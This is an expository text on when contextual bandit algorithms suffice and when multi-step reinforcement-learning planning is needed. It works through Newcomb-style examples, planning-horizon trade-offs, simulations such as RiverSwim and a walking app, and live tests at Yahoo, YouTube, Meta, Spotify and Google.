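In some problems, rewards depend on the probabilities with which the agent chooses each action, as well as on the action it takes. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, is one example. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that contains a smaller sum than the closed box may hold. A predictor filled the closed box earlier, but only if it expected the agent to leave the open one.

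In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the open box holds 5 and the closed box holds 10 with probability p, where p is the probability that the agent takes only the closed box. Taking one box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. For any fixed p, taking both is better by 5. But the expected reward of the whole policy is

p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest at p = 1. A learner that compares the two actions moves towards taking both boxes and ends up with 5, although always taking one would earn 10.

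Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result for learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the resulting policy must be what they call ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is optimal given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

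The learner may also never settle on a policy. In another example from Bell and colleagues, an agent earns 10 if it goes to a different city from an opponent who can predict its policy. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with equal probability. An ε-greedy learner whose exploration fades cannot settle on that policy because it always strongly favours one city. However, some value-based learners find the best policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their probabilities. Bell and colleagues also expect most real problems to depend only partly on the policy.

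A different approach is to evaluate whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that keeps a set of possible models and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It is a proof of concept for problems without states, and it starts with a description of the type of environment it faces.

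In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done in other situations. They argue that an agent must take its own behaviour into account to do well across many of these environments.

### What counts as one action

In Newcomb's problem, a learner could treat each value of p as an arm and hold it fixed long enough for the predictor to adjust. It would then average 5 for p = 0, 7.5 for p = 0.5 and 10 for p = 1, and an ordinary bandit algorithm would find the best of the three. So whether a problem is a bandit problem depends partly on what the modeller counts as one action.

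If a treatment has three stages with a choice of two drugs at each, and the doctor fixes the whole course in advance, there are eight possible courses. Each course can be an arm, with the patient's final health as its reward. The drug given at one stage may strongly affect the next stage, but the problem is still a bandit as long as one patient's course does not affect other patients.

If the doctor observes after each stage whether the patient has improved, she can adapt the rest of the course. There is one choice at the first stage, one for each of two results at the second, and one for each of four histories at the third. That makes seven choices between two drugs, or 2^7 = 128 possible plans. Treating each plan as an arm still gives a bandit problem, but with many arms. If a patient's prospects depend only on the stage and the latest result, an MDP has five states in which the doctor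 chooses, and ten combinations of state and drug. The MDP makes better use of the data when that assumption is true, but the bandit formulation doesn't require it.

Rohde describes a similar choice for recommender systems. A site can treat a complete recommendation policy as the action and the user's initial features as the context. This accounts for fatigue and any other effect within the user's visits, but the site can test only a few policies. Alternatively, the site can treat each recommendation as a separate bandit decision. This provides far more data, but it requires the value of a user's visits to be a sum of separate rewards, each of which depends only on the current recommendation and the user's initial interests.

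The same choice arises with a language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a user asks one question and rates the answer, the problem is a contextual bandit in which the question is the context, the whole answer is the action, and the rating is the reward. This is true even though 50,000 possible tokens allow about 10^940 different answers of 200 tokens. If each token is treated as an action instead, the problem is an MDP whose state is the text so far. The transitions within an answer are known exactly, since adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text.

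If a conversation continues, a language model's answer affects what the user writes next, so treating each answer as a separate bandit decision leaves out part of its effect. A complete solution may get a higher rating now than a question about what the user needs, even if the question would lead to a better result three messages later. Treating the model's policy for an entire conversation as the action makes the problem a bandit again, but gives only one reward per conversation. This also fails if users return and their earlier conversations influence later ones.

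### When a wrong model is good enough

Rohde argues that the contextual bandit, though an imperfect model, is still a promising way to improve recommender systems, mainly because the alternatives need too much data. In Rohde's example, a site has 1,000 kinds of user interest and 1,000 items. For each interest, one item has a click rate of 0.9 percent and the others 0.1 percent. Estimating the difference between two items' click rates with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 showings of each item by the usual formula, although Rohde gives 100,000. At 10,000 showings each, the million combinations of interest and item would need ten billion showings. If the response also depended on the previous item, the site would need ten trillion. Rohde therefore doubts that anyone can reliably compare sequential strategies from logged data.

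This argument is based on the difficulty of estimation and does not measure how much the simpler model loses. Links between similar users and items would reduce the data both models need, but the basic point holds for much smaller problems. In the example with two types of article, A has an immediate advantage of 2 percentage points. As long as its carryover is less than 2 points, A is also better in the long run, and the bandit algorithm makes the right choice despite its wrong model. Similarly, on the news site with the mood effect, the myopic policy remained optimal when articles affected mood only slightly.

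A somewhat larger carryover may still not justify a more complicated model. If the carryover is 3 points, always showing A gives a click rate of 7 percent, compared with 8 percent for B. A site that expects 5,000 more visits would lose 50 clicks by ignoring the carryover. But to detect a 1-point difference reliably, it would need about 11,000 visits, half from readers who see only A and half from readers who see only B, even if visits were otherwise independent. The site would run out of visits before the experiment finished.

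The effect that matters is the total over all later visits, which can be large even if the effect on each visit is small. Suppose an A lowers the click rate at the next visit by only 0.4 points, and the effect then fades by a tenth with each further visit. The effects add up to 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4 points, so the click rate from always showing A is again 6 percent. Detecting the effect on the next visit alone would take about 35,000 visits after each type of article. Once the effect has built up among readers who always see the same type, about 1,300 visits from each group would be enough.

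## Simulations that compare bandit methods with multi-step planning

Measuring how much a learner loses by ignoring delayed effects requires knowing the best policy. Nobody knows it for a real website or health app, so true regret can't be observed in practice, as Gazi and colleagues point out. In a simulation, researchers choose the transition probabilities, so they can calculate the best policy and run a bandit algorithm and an MDP algorithm on the same problem many times.

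### RiverSwim and a walking app

Zhang and colleagues compared bandit methods with multi-step planning on test problems including RiverSwim, in which a swimmer moves among six positions along a river for 100 steps per episode. Swimming left, with the current, is easy and earns a small reward at the left end. Swimming right often fails but earns a much larger reward at the right end. Neither direction earns anything in between, so a swimmer considering only immediate rewards has no reason to keep going right.

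RiverSwim has a bandit twin with the same rewards, in which the next position is equally likely to be any of the six, whatever the swimmer does. The myopic policy is optimal there. Zhang and colleagues also mixed the two:

P_λ = (1 − λ) P_bandit + λ P_MDP.

At λ = 0 actions have no influence on the next position, and at λ = 1 they have their full influence.

The second problem is a simulated phone app that suggests walks several times a day. It has 24 states, which combine the time of day, the weather, whether the user is engaged with the app and whether she has met her step goal. The reward is the logarithm of her step count shortly afterwards. Sending a message always brings the higher immediate reward, so the myopic policy always sends one. According to the paper, a message makes a disengaged user more likely to stay disengaged and helps keep an engaged user engaged.

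The transition tables in the appendix match this description only if their labels are swapped. With the labels swapped, the myopic policy, which always sends a message, earns a long-run average of 1.17 per decision. This is 18 percent below the best policy, which messages only engaged users and earns 1.43. With the labels as printed, the myopic policy earns 1.12, which is 9 percent below the 1.23 earned by the best policy, which skips engaged users who have met their goal.

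### A test for bandit structure

Zhang and colleagues designed a learner called BHT-RL for cases where nobody knows whether actions affect later states. Its null hypothesis, H₀, is that P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s) for every state and action. The alternative, H₁, is that the action matters in at least one state. The user supplies a prior probability for H₀, which was 0.5 in the experiments, along with one bandit algorithm and one MDP algorithm. Before each episode, BHT-RL goes through four steps:

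1. It counts how often each next state has followed each combination of state and action.
2. It calculates how probable these counts are under each hypothesis. Under H₀, all actions in a state share one set of unknown transition probabilities. Under H₁, each action has its own set. The probability under H₁ divided by the probability under H₀ is the Bayes factor.
3. It combines the Bayes factor with the prior to get the current probability of H₀.
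4. With that probability, it uses the bandit algorithm for the whole episode. Otherwise it uses the MDP algorithm. Both algorithms learn from the results.

Suppose the news site has shown each of its two articles to engaged readers ten times, and all values of each transition probability are equally likely in advance. If nine readers were engaged at the next visit after the useful article and one after clickbait, the Bayes factor is about 320, and the probability of H₀ falls from 0.5 to 0.003. If the counts are six and four, the Bayes factor is 0.73 and the probability of H₀ rises from 0.5 to 0.58, because a difference that small is common when the articles have no effect, and H₁ also assigns probability to much larger differences that did not occur. If each article is shown 100 times and the counts are 60 and 40, the probability of H₀ falls to 0.10.

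In the walking app, BHT-RL tests only engagement and the step goal, so it compares transitions among four combinations instead of 24 states.

If both algorithms use Thompson sampling, BHT-RL is also Thompson sampling, with a prior that mixes the two hypotheses. An existing result therefore bounds its regret, averaged over that prior, at order HS√(AT) up to logarithmic factors. This bound is no better for bandits than for other MDPs, so the evidence that the method adapts to bandits comes from the simulations.

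### Which algorithm had the lowest regret

Zhang and colleagues ran each simulation 100 times and reported regret only in graphs. Bandit Thompson sampling had clearly lower regret than MDP Thompson sampling in the bandit version of RiverSwim, but clearly higher regret in RiverSwim itself. BHT-RL did better than the algorithm that didn't suit the problem, and usually about as well as the one that did.

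The main exception was the walking app at intermediate values of λ, where MDP Thompson sampling had lower regret. In this app, a message changes the chance of any one combination of engagement and goal by at most 15 percentage points at λ = 1 and 9 at λ = 0.6. BHT-RL needs many episodes to detect differences this small, and until then it often uses the bandit algorithm. It also did worse than MDP Thompson sampling when the prior strongly favoured transitions to only a few next states, because the transitions in these problems did not follow that pattern.

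BHT-RL also had lower regret than UBEV-S and EULER, two optimistic algorithms designed for the same uncertainty. Zanette and Brunskill proved that UBEV-S, an MDP algorithm, can nearly match the bandit rate. Their later algorithm, EULER, has optimal worst-case bounds for both kinds of problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher regret of these algorithms to loose confidence bounds, and the formulas for UBEV-S support this explanation. After 100 trials of an action in a RiverSwim state, UBEV-S adds about 0.40 to the estimated reward, although the standard error of that estimate is about 0.01. Its bonus for uncertain transitions should shrink if all states turn out to be about equally valuable, but in RiverSwim this reduction cannot begin until the algorithm has tried each action it currently favours about 18 million times.

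All these simulations gave the learner the full state. With an incomplete record, the test can miss a delayed effect or falsely detect one. In the earlier website example, each article of type A lowers the click rate at the next visit. If the site does not record the previous article, every visit has the same recorded state. The data are then equally probable under both hypotheses, so the probability of H₀ stays at its prior value no matter how many visits the site observes.

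The opposite error can occur if conditions change. A site might show mostly clickbait in January and mostly useful articles in February, when readers are more engaged for some other reason. The test would count the difference as an effect of the articles. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes fixed transition probabilities.

### Why ignoring a real effect can help

A bandit algorithm can outperform multi-step planning when actions affect later states, because estimating a small effect may lead to worse decisions than ignoring it. Suppose the news site knows its rewards, and an engaged reader is still engaged at the next visit with probability 0.52 after the useful article and 0.48 after clickbait. Clickbait earns 0.1 more now. Engagement at the next visit is worth about 0.6, so the useful article gains about 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 later, and clickbait is the right choice.

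A site that plans ahead has to estimate the two probabilities. It will choose the useful article if the estimated difference exceeds 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percentage points. After ten showings of each article, this happens by chance 31 percent of the time. A bandit algorithm never makes this mistake because it treats the difference as zero. But if the true probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, ten showings of each would almost always be enough for the planner to choose correctly, while the bandit algorithm would still choose the wrong article.

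Choosing a planning horizon involves a trade-off between bias and variance. A short horizon causes systematic error because it leaves out later consequences, but it makes the decision less sensitive to noise in the estimated transitions. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) analyses this trade-off for a learner that estimates an MDP from data and then plans as if the estimates were exact. The paper distinguishes the true discount factor γ*, which defines how good a policy is, from the planning discount factor γ, which the learner can choose freely.

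If the rewards are known and no state has ties, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, whatever the transition probabilities are. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal, each for some set of transition probabilities. With ten states and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 2⁸ = 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, noise is more likely to make a poor policy look best, much as a flexible statistical model is more likely to overfit.

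For rewards between 0 and 1 and n observations of each state-action pair, Jiang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in any state is at most

(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2 / (1 − γ)²) √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n),

where N is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The first term is the bias, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ*. The second reflects estimation error, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

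The bound shows the direction of the trade-off but is too loose to be used to choose the horizon. With ten states, two actions, 25 observations per state-action pair, γ* = 0.99 and 95 percent confidence, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, where it limits the loss to 99.7, but no policy can lose more than 100 in such a problem anyway.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The learner received 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions, or an average of 2.5 to 25 observations per state-action pair. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. This corresponds to a horizon of about two or three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor.

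Limited computation had a similar effect in a simulated exploration task called RockSample. The planner had an accurate simulator but could try only a limited number of action sequences before each move. It earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased as the number of sequences rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

The random MDPs probably make short horizons look better than they would in many applications. Each action leads at random to one of five states out of ten, so its influence fades quickly. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) generated similar random problems in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*. When the learner knew the true transitions in those problems, even the myopic policy lost less than 5 percent of the best achievable value on average. In RiverSwim, the myopic policy misses most of the available reward.

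### Choosing the horizon from data

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the planning discount factor by cross-validation. The learner splits its data into three parts, estimates an MDP from two of them, and computes a policy for each candidate discount factor. It then evaluates these policies in an MDP estimated from the third part, using the true discount factor. It repeats this with each part held out in turn and picks the candidate with the best average. Over 10,000 random MDPs, this method performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every sample size, whereas fixed values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 each did poorly at some sizes. The method can be biased when validation data are scarce, because the MDP estimated from them contains too little randomness and may favour a myopic policy.

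How much to shorten the planning horizon also depends on where the data came from. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that, for several standard learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a penalty term to the objective. In its experiments, the benefit depended on the amount and distribution of the data, and on how quickly the process forgets its starting state. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared a shorter horizon with two alternatives, a Bayesian prior on the transitions and planning over randomised policies. The best choice depended on the MDP and on the policy that collected the data.

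A single horizon may not suit every state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon for each state according to how much model error accumulates around it. This made learning considerably more efficient in the paper's experiments.

Planning further ahead with a learned simulator can also reduce performance. The planner in *HaM-World* (2026) uses a learned model to search for a good sequence of actions, takes the first action, and plans again. By default, it plans six steps ahead. When the researchers changed only this horizon, the best setting was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 percent lower than at six steps. This supports limiting the length of a plan, but the best horizon on every task was still much longer than a bandit algorithm's single step.

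Lefebvre and Durand relate the choice of horizon to how much actions influence states. They use action variation, a measure from Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. Action variation is the largest difference that the choice of action makes to the distribution of the next state, and it is zero in a contextual bandit. Their bound on the loss from a short horizon requires the true transition probabilities, so it can guide the choice of horizon but does not provide an automatic way to set it.

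They also argue that short horizons suit agents that only partly observe the state. They took 10,000 random ten-state MDPs and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The horizon needed for the best policy tended to fall, and with a single observation the myopic policy was always best.

However, this calculation assumes that all the hidden states behind an observation are equally likely, whatever the agent did before. It therefore leaves out the effect of past actions on the hidden state, which would make a longer horizon useful. On the website with articles A and B, the hidden state is the previous article. Treating the two possibilities as equally likely makes A look better, although always showing B earns more clicks.

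Lefebvre and Durand's other experiment does not have this problem. They trained a standard deep-learning agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98. The largest discount factor worked best when the agent's sensors were accurate. With moderate sensor noise, a smaller one could do better, and with heavy noise the agent failed with all five. They trained only ten agents per setting.

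*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against shortening the horizon when the learner has only a fixed log of past data. Two policies may differ only in effects that appear many steps later, and a learner with a short horizon discards that difference. More data cannot restore it, just as more data did not help the bandit learner on the news site where articles strongly affect the reader's mood.

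### Simulated users of a toothbrushing app

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, used the bias–variance argument to choose an algorithm for Oralytics, the toothbrushing app discussed earlier. They thought an MDP was more realistic, but each user would provide only 140 decisions, with noisy brushing times and few recorded features. They judged that estimates of delayed effects would often be too inaccurate to help, so they chose a contextual bandit algorithm. They describe it as an extreme form of regularisation with a discount factor of zero.

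In the random MDPs of Jiang and colleagues, the best planning discount factor averaged at least 0.4 even with the least data, so these results alone do not justify a discount factor of zero. But the rewards in these MDPs were much less noisy than brushing times, and more noise strengthens the case for a simple model.

Trella and colleagues tested six contextual bandit algorithms, all using Thompson sampling, on simulated users modelled on 32 participants in an earlier study. Those participants had received no messages, so the researchers had to choose plausible effects for the messages with help from experts in oral and behavioural health. The algorithms differed in their model of brushing time and in how many users' data they combined. The zero-inflated model accounted for the roughly 40 percent of sessions in which participants did not brush. Each simulated study had 72 users, and the researchers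 ran 100 studies for each algorithm in each of four environments.

| Users whose data are combined | Linear model: average brushing time in seconds, lowest and highest environment | Zero-inflated model: the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 97.2 to 105.6 | 100.0 to 109.4 |
| Four | 99.8 to 109.5 | 100.5 to 110.2 |
| All 72 | 101.3 to 111.2 | 100.8 to 110.5 |

Combining all users' data improved the linear model by 4 to 6 seconds in every environment, even where users responded differently to messages. Here too, the reduction in noise outweighed the added bias. With all users combined, the linear model beat the zero-inflated one by only 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, or about one standard error. None of the candidates planned ahead, so the tests do not show whether an MDP algorithm would have done better.

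In their paper on reward design, Trella and colleagues added a delayed effect to the simulation. Users became less responsive to messages if they had recently received them at more than about 80 percent of decision times, or more than about 50 percent if they were already brushing well. Depending on the version of the simulation, their response fell to 80 percent of its previous size, fell to 50 percent, or disappeared. It could recover after a week if the messages became less frequent.

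The researchers compared bandit algorithms with different penalties for sending messages too often. The algorithm with no penalty had the worst results in every version, both for the average user and for users in the lowest quarter. Larger penalties tended to work better when the delayed effect was stronger.

However, the penalty had an advantage in the simulation because the simulated users became less responsive under exactly the conditions that triggered it. The result shows that a bandit algorithm can account for a delayed effect if its designers know when the effect occurs. The researchers had no data on when or how much real users tire of messages, because they modelled the simulated users on 13 people who had never received any.

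## Field experiments in recommendation and health

Outside simulations, nobody knows the best policy, so researchers compare algorithms on real people. These comparisons can test whether choosing actions by context yields more reward than treating everyone alike and, separately, estimate how much reward an algorithm loses by ignoring delayed effects.

### News articles on Yahoo's front page

In 2009, Yahoo's front page gave its most prominent spot to one news article from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) studied how many more clicks the site could get by choosing the article to suit each visitor. For a random sample of visits, the site showed a random article from the pool and recorded the visitor's features, the article, and whether the visitor clicked. The researchers then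 tested several algorithms on these records using a method called replay.

Replay goes through the log one visit at a time. The algorithm sees the visitor's features and picks an article. If it picks the one she saw, replay counts the result and lets the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise replay discards the visit, since nobody knows whether she would have clicked on a different article. With K articles, replay keeps one visit in K on average. Because the site picked articles at random, the kept visits are a fair sample of all visits, and the click rate in replay is correct on average.

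Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm on one day of data and then ran it once on a week of data, about 36 million visits. For each visitor, the contextual algorithms received a constant and five numbers describing how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random articles. "Ordinary traffic" is the rate the site would get by always showing the article with the highest current estimated click rate. "Exploring traffic" is the rate on the visits the algorithm learns from.

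| Algorithm | Ordinary traffic | Exploring traffic | Ordinary traffic, learning from 1% of the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε-greedy, no context | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 |
| Upper confidence bound, no context | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy with context | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, separate weights for each article | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some weights shared | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 |

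In ordinary traffic, LinUCB got 12.5 percent more clicks than the ε-greedy algorithm that ignored context. Most of this gain came from context, since adding it to ε-greedy raised clicks by 10.8 percent. LinUCB also did 11 percent better than a policy that ignored context but knew each article's average click rate from the full log, a gap that better exploration alone could not have closed. In exploring traffic, the confidence bonus mattered more. Using the bonus without context raised clicks by 18 percent over ε-greedy, and LinUCB added only another 5 percent.

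With 1 percent of the data (last column), LinUCB beat the context-free confidence bound by only 2 percent when it had to learn separate weights for each article. When clicks on one article also informed the predictions for others, the lead was 9 percent.

### Replay compared with live traffic

Replay relies on the bandit assumption. Visitors in the log had seen random articles on their earlier visits, regardless of what the tested algorithm would have shown them, so replay cannot measure how the algorithm's earlier choices would affect later visits. The Yahoo result is therefore evidence only about the effect of using context.

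In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), the same team checked replay against live traffic and found a delayed effect. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo served one group of users whichever article had the highest estimated click rate. The researchers replayed the same choices on about 40 million visits where the article had been chosen at random. The pool held about 20 articles, so replay kept about 2 million of those visits.

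The best article often stayed the same for a while, so live users saw it repeatedly, while users in the random log mostly saw a new article each time. The researchers suspected that people click less on an article they have already passed over, so they counted consecutive views of the same article as one visit. After this correction, the replayed and live click rates were very close, both for individual articles and for each day.

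They also tested replay on algorithms that learn as they go. Business rules sometimes forced an article onto the live page, so they checked only whether replayed click rates were off by the same factor for different algorithms. For each day and algorithm, they divided the replayed click rate by the live one. If the factor is the same for two algorithms, plotting one's ratios against the other's should give a slope of about 1. The slope was 1.02 for two simple algorithms, one that chose for all users together and one that chose separately for 18 groups defined by age and gender. It was 1.11 when the second algorithm was a more finely personalised model.

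Li and colleagues attribute such differences to business rules, delays in updating the models and time-outs in fetching users' features, and they consider replay a reliable way to compare algorithms. But a discrepancy of 11 percent is almost as large as the 12.5 percent gain from context in their other paper, so that figure is only a rough estimate of the gain on a live site. Chance is a smaller concern, because when the researchers replayed LinUCB on 100 random halves of one day's data, the standard deviation of its click rate was about 1 percent of the average.

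### Rankings that count later behaviour

Several live tests address the other question. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of an algorithm called SlateQ on YouTube. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a change to an auction at Meta in which advertisers bid to have their items recommended. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) reports two tests of podcast recommendations at Spotify.

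| Test | Length | What the control maximised | What the treatment took into account | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube home page | 3 weeks | Immediate engagement | Engagement at later visits | More engagement time per session |
| Meta auction | 6 weeks | Bid × predicted conversion rate | Conversions over about two weeks | 4 to 10% more conversions |
| Spotify banner | 1 week, then 60 days of follow-up | Chance of a first listen | Days of listening to the same show | 81% more minutes on the recommended show, among affected users |
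| Spotify shelf | 9 weeks | Chance of a first listen | Days of listening to the same show | 1.7% more podcast minutes in week 8 |

Each control used the context to predict an immediate response and ranked items by that prediction, without deliberate exploration. The controls were therefore both myopic and greedy. A contextual bandit algorithm that explored deliberately might have collected better data and narrowed the gap, so these tests do not measure exactly how much such an algorithm loses by ignoring the future.

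Each treatment estimated an item's later value on the assumption that the system would stay the same, then gave more weight to items with high estimates, without planning a whole sequence of recommendations. Repeating the estimation and reweighting with fresh data could bring further gains.

The YouTube test best isolates the effect of the horizon. The new ranker had the same network structure, input features and predictions for other objectives as the production system, but it replaced the estimate of immediate engagement with one that also counted later visits, discounted by the time between them. Engagement time rose consistently and significantly, though the paper gives the size of the gain only in a graph.

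To make the calculation feasible, Ie and colleagues assumed that a user picks at most one video from a list, and that only this video affects her later behaviour. The value of a list is then the sum of its videos' values, each weighted by the probability that she picks that video. In a simulation with 20 videos and lists of three, a learner built on this assumption improved on random lists by 6.3 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for a learner that treated each of the 1,140 possible lists as a separate action.

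The gain in Meta's auction is harder to interpret because the treatment changed the goal as well as the horizon. The control ranked items by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted conversion rate. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a subscription. The treatment added a term for the expected number of conversions over about two weeks, including any immediate one. Xu and colleagues limited this term to 8 percent of an item's score.

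Such a term can raise conversions even if recommendations have no delayed effects. Suppose item A has a bid of 10 and a conversion rate of 1 percent, while item B has a bid of 4.95 and a rate of 2 percent. The control scores them 0.100 and 0.099 and shows A. Adding 0.2 times the conversion rate changes the scores to 0.102 and 0.103, so the treatment shows B and doubles the immediate conversions. A third group, whose ranking added a term for immediate conversions only, would have helped distinguish the two explanations. The new model may also have predicted immediate conversions better than the old one did.

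The test had about 40 million users in each group, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall gain. But the researchers chose the weight of the new term after several earlier live tests, and they tried to keep the number of items shown about the same in both groups.

### One podcast and the next 60 days

Spotify's banner test covered twelve markets. During one week, each user saw a single recommendation for a podcast she had never listened to. Editors had picked between 3 and 74 eligible shows in each market, all of them exclusive to Spotify. The researchers divided users at random into four groups. The control group saw the show with the highest predicted chance of a first listen. For the main treatment group, the system scored each show by

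P(she listens now) × (1 + D),

where D is the number of further days on which the system expects her to return to the show within 60 days. D depends on her tastes. A third group's scores used the average D for all users, and a fourth group's used its square root, which gives less weight to differences between shows.

Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of trying a comedy show and, if she tries it, would listen on an average of two days, including the first. She has a 6 percent chance of trying a history show but would listen to it on an average of five days. The control recommends the comedy because she is more likely to try it. The treatment recommends the history show because it has more expected days of listening (0.06 × 5 = 0.30, compared with 0.10 × 2 = 0.20). The treatment therefore produces fewer first listens but 50 percent more days of listening.

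The real results followed this pattern. Users in the main treatment group were less likely to try the recommended show, but over 60 days they listened to it on 32 percent more days and for 81 percent more minutes. The median also rose by more than 80 percent, so a few enthusiasts did not account for the increase.

These figures leave out the 37 percent of users for whom all four methods would have picked the same show. If those users listened about as much as the control group did, the average gain across all users would be about 51 percent.

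The test shows how much the choice of reward can matter, but it did not require planning over a sequence of recommendations. Each user got one recommendation from the test, and the reward was that user's later listening to the show. A contextual bandit algorithm could learn the same policy if it waited 60 days for each reward. So when each action has its own measurable result, much of the loss from a short horizon may be avoidable without an MDP algorithm.

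In the nine-week test, the new ranking controlled a row of podcasts near the top of the home screen, drawn from tens of thousands of eligible shows. Total podcast listening in the eighth week was 1.7 percent higher than in the control group. This increase is much smaller than the 81 percent mainly because it counts all podcast listening, wherever users found the show. The number of users who found a show they kept listening to rose by 5.4 percent.

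The increase in total podcast listening suggests that the new shows did not simply displace other podcasts. They may still have displaced music, which the measure excludes. The benefit took weeks to appear in full, so a two-week test would have underestimated it.

### Assumptions that replace data

Maystre and colleagues encountered the shortage of data that Rohde warned about. They tried to distinguish the banner test's control and treatment policies by each user's total podcast minutes over 60 days. Even with 2.56 million recommendations, they could not separate the difference from noise, because one recommendation has little influence on two months of listening.

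They got around the problem with two main assumptions:

- Future listening to a show depends on whether the system recommends that show now, but not on which other show it recommends instead.
- The recommendation affects later listening to the show only through whether the user listens to it now. Someone who tries a show because of a banner is then as likely to return as a similar user who found it by searching.

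Under these assumptions, the system can use recent recommendations to estimate the chance of a first listen, and use discoveries made anywhere in the app over a long period to estimate how often people return. In the researchers' comparison, the standard error of the combined estimate was less than 1/350 of that for total listening. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, measuring total listening as precisely would take more than 120,000 times as much data.

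This precision is useful only if the assumptions are roughly true. A successful recommendation can replace other listening, and a poor one can annoy the user into closing the app. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but leave them out of the model. They did check the second assumption. The model was trained on discoveries from all parts of the app, and its predictions for people who discovered a show through the banner matched their later behaviour almost perfectly.

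Crediting a recommendation with all later listening works for a new show because few people would have found the show on their own. In another comparison, when the app withheld the recommendation, users were about a tenth as likely to discover the show. This method would fail for a familiar show because a regular listener might have played it anyway, so the model subtracts the predicted listening without a recommendation. Maystre and colleagues had only offline evidence for this version.

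### Slow effects and shared data

The usual live test, which divides users into two groups, can miss benefits that reach both groups. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, using a Google short-video platform with billions of users. They report that such tests of exploration often find neutral or even negative effects on engagement. Recommending videos whose appeal is uncertain reduces engagement somewhat at first, and when exploration uncovers a good video, the control group's ranker can recommend it too.

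To solve this, the experiment divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5 percent of users explore 5 percent of the videos. The treatment reserved some slots for new and rarely watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these slots. Within a week of that point, 119 percent more videos in the treatment group than in the control group had received over 100 further positive responses. Over three months, about 50 percent more videos passed thresholds between 10,000 and 10 million.

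The gap widened over time because creators in the treatment group produced more videos that later succeeded. Exploration had changed which arms were available later, an effect that bandit models exclude.

Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger supply of videos by hiding a random share of videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. Users counted as satisfied if a model based on surveys predicted that they had a good experience. The result supports the argument that exploration has long-term value, but only indirectly, because hiding random videos is not the exact opposite of discovering new ones.

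They also compared a contextual bandit with a short-term predictor, the production ranker. The bandit replaced one of the ranker's predictions, whether a user would finish a video, with a random draw by Thompson sampling. Over six weeks, positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6 percent, depending on the age of the videos, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. They divided users in the ordinary way for this test, so the result may understate the effect.

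Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, found signs that the control group in an experiment at Meta benefited from the treatment group's exploration. The treatment added a confidence bonus for topics that a user had rarely seen. For the first three weeks, both groups used a ranking model trained on everyone's data. The treatment increased the number of videos played at first, but the gain then shrank. For the next two weeks, each group had a model trained only on its own data, and the gain grew again. The overall gain was about 0.5 percent.

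The leak would explain this pattern, though the novelty of the topics may also have contributed to the early gain. These tests suggest that exploration adds modest benefits to those of a short-term predictor. They do not show whether a bandit algorithm with exploration would have matched the long-term rankings at Spotify or YouTube, because the products and measures differ.

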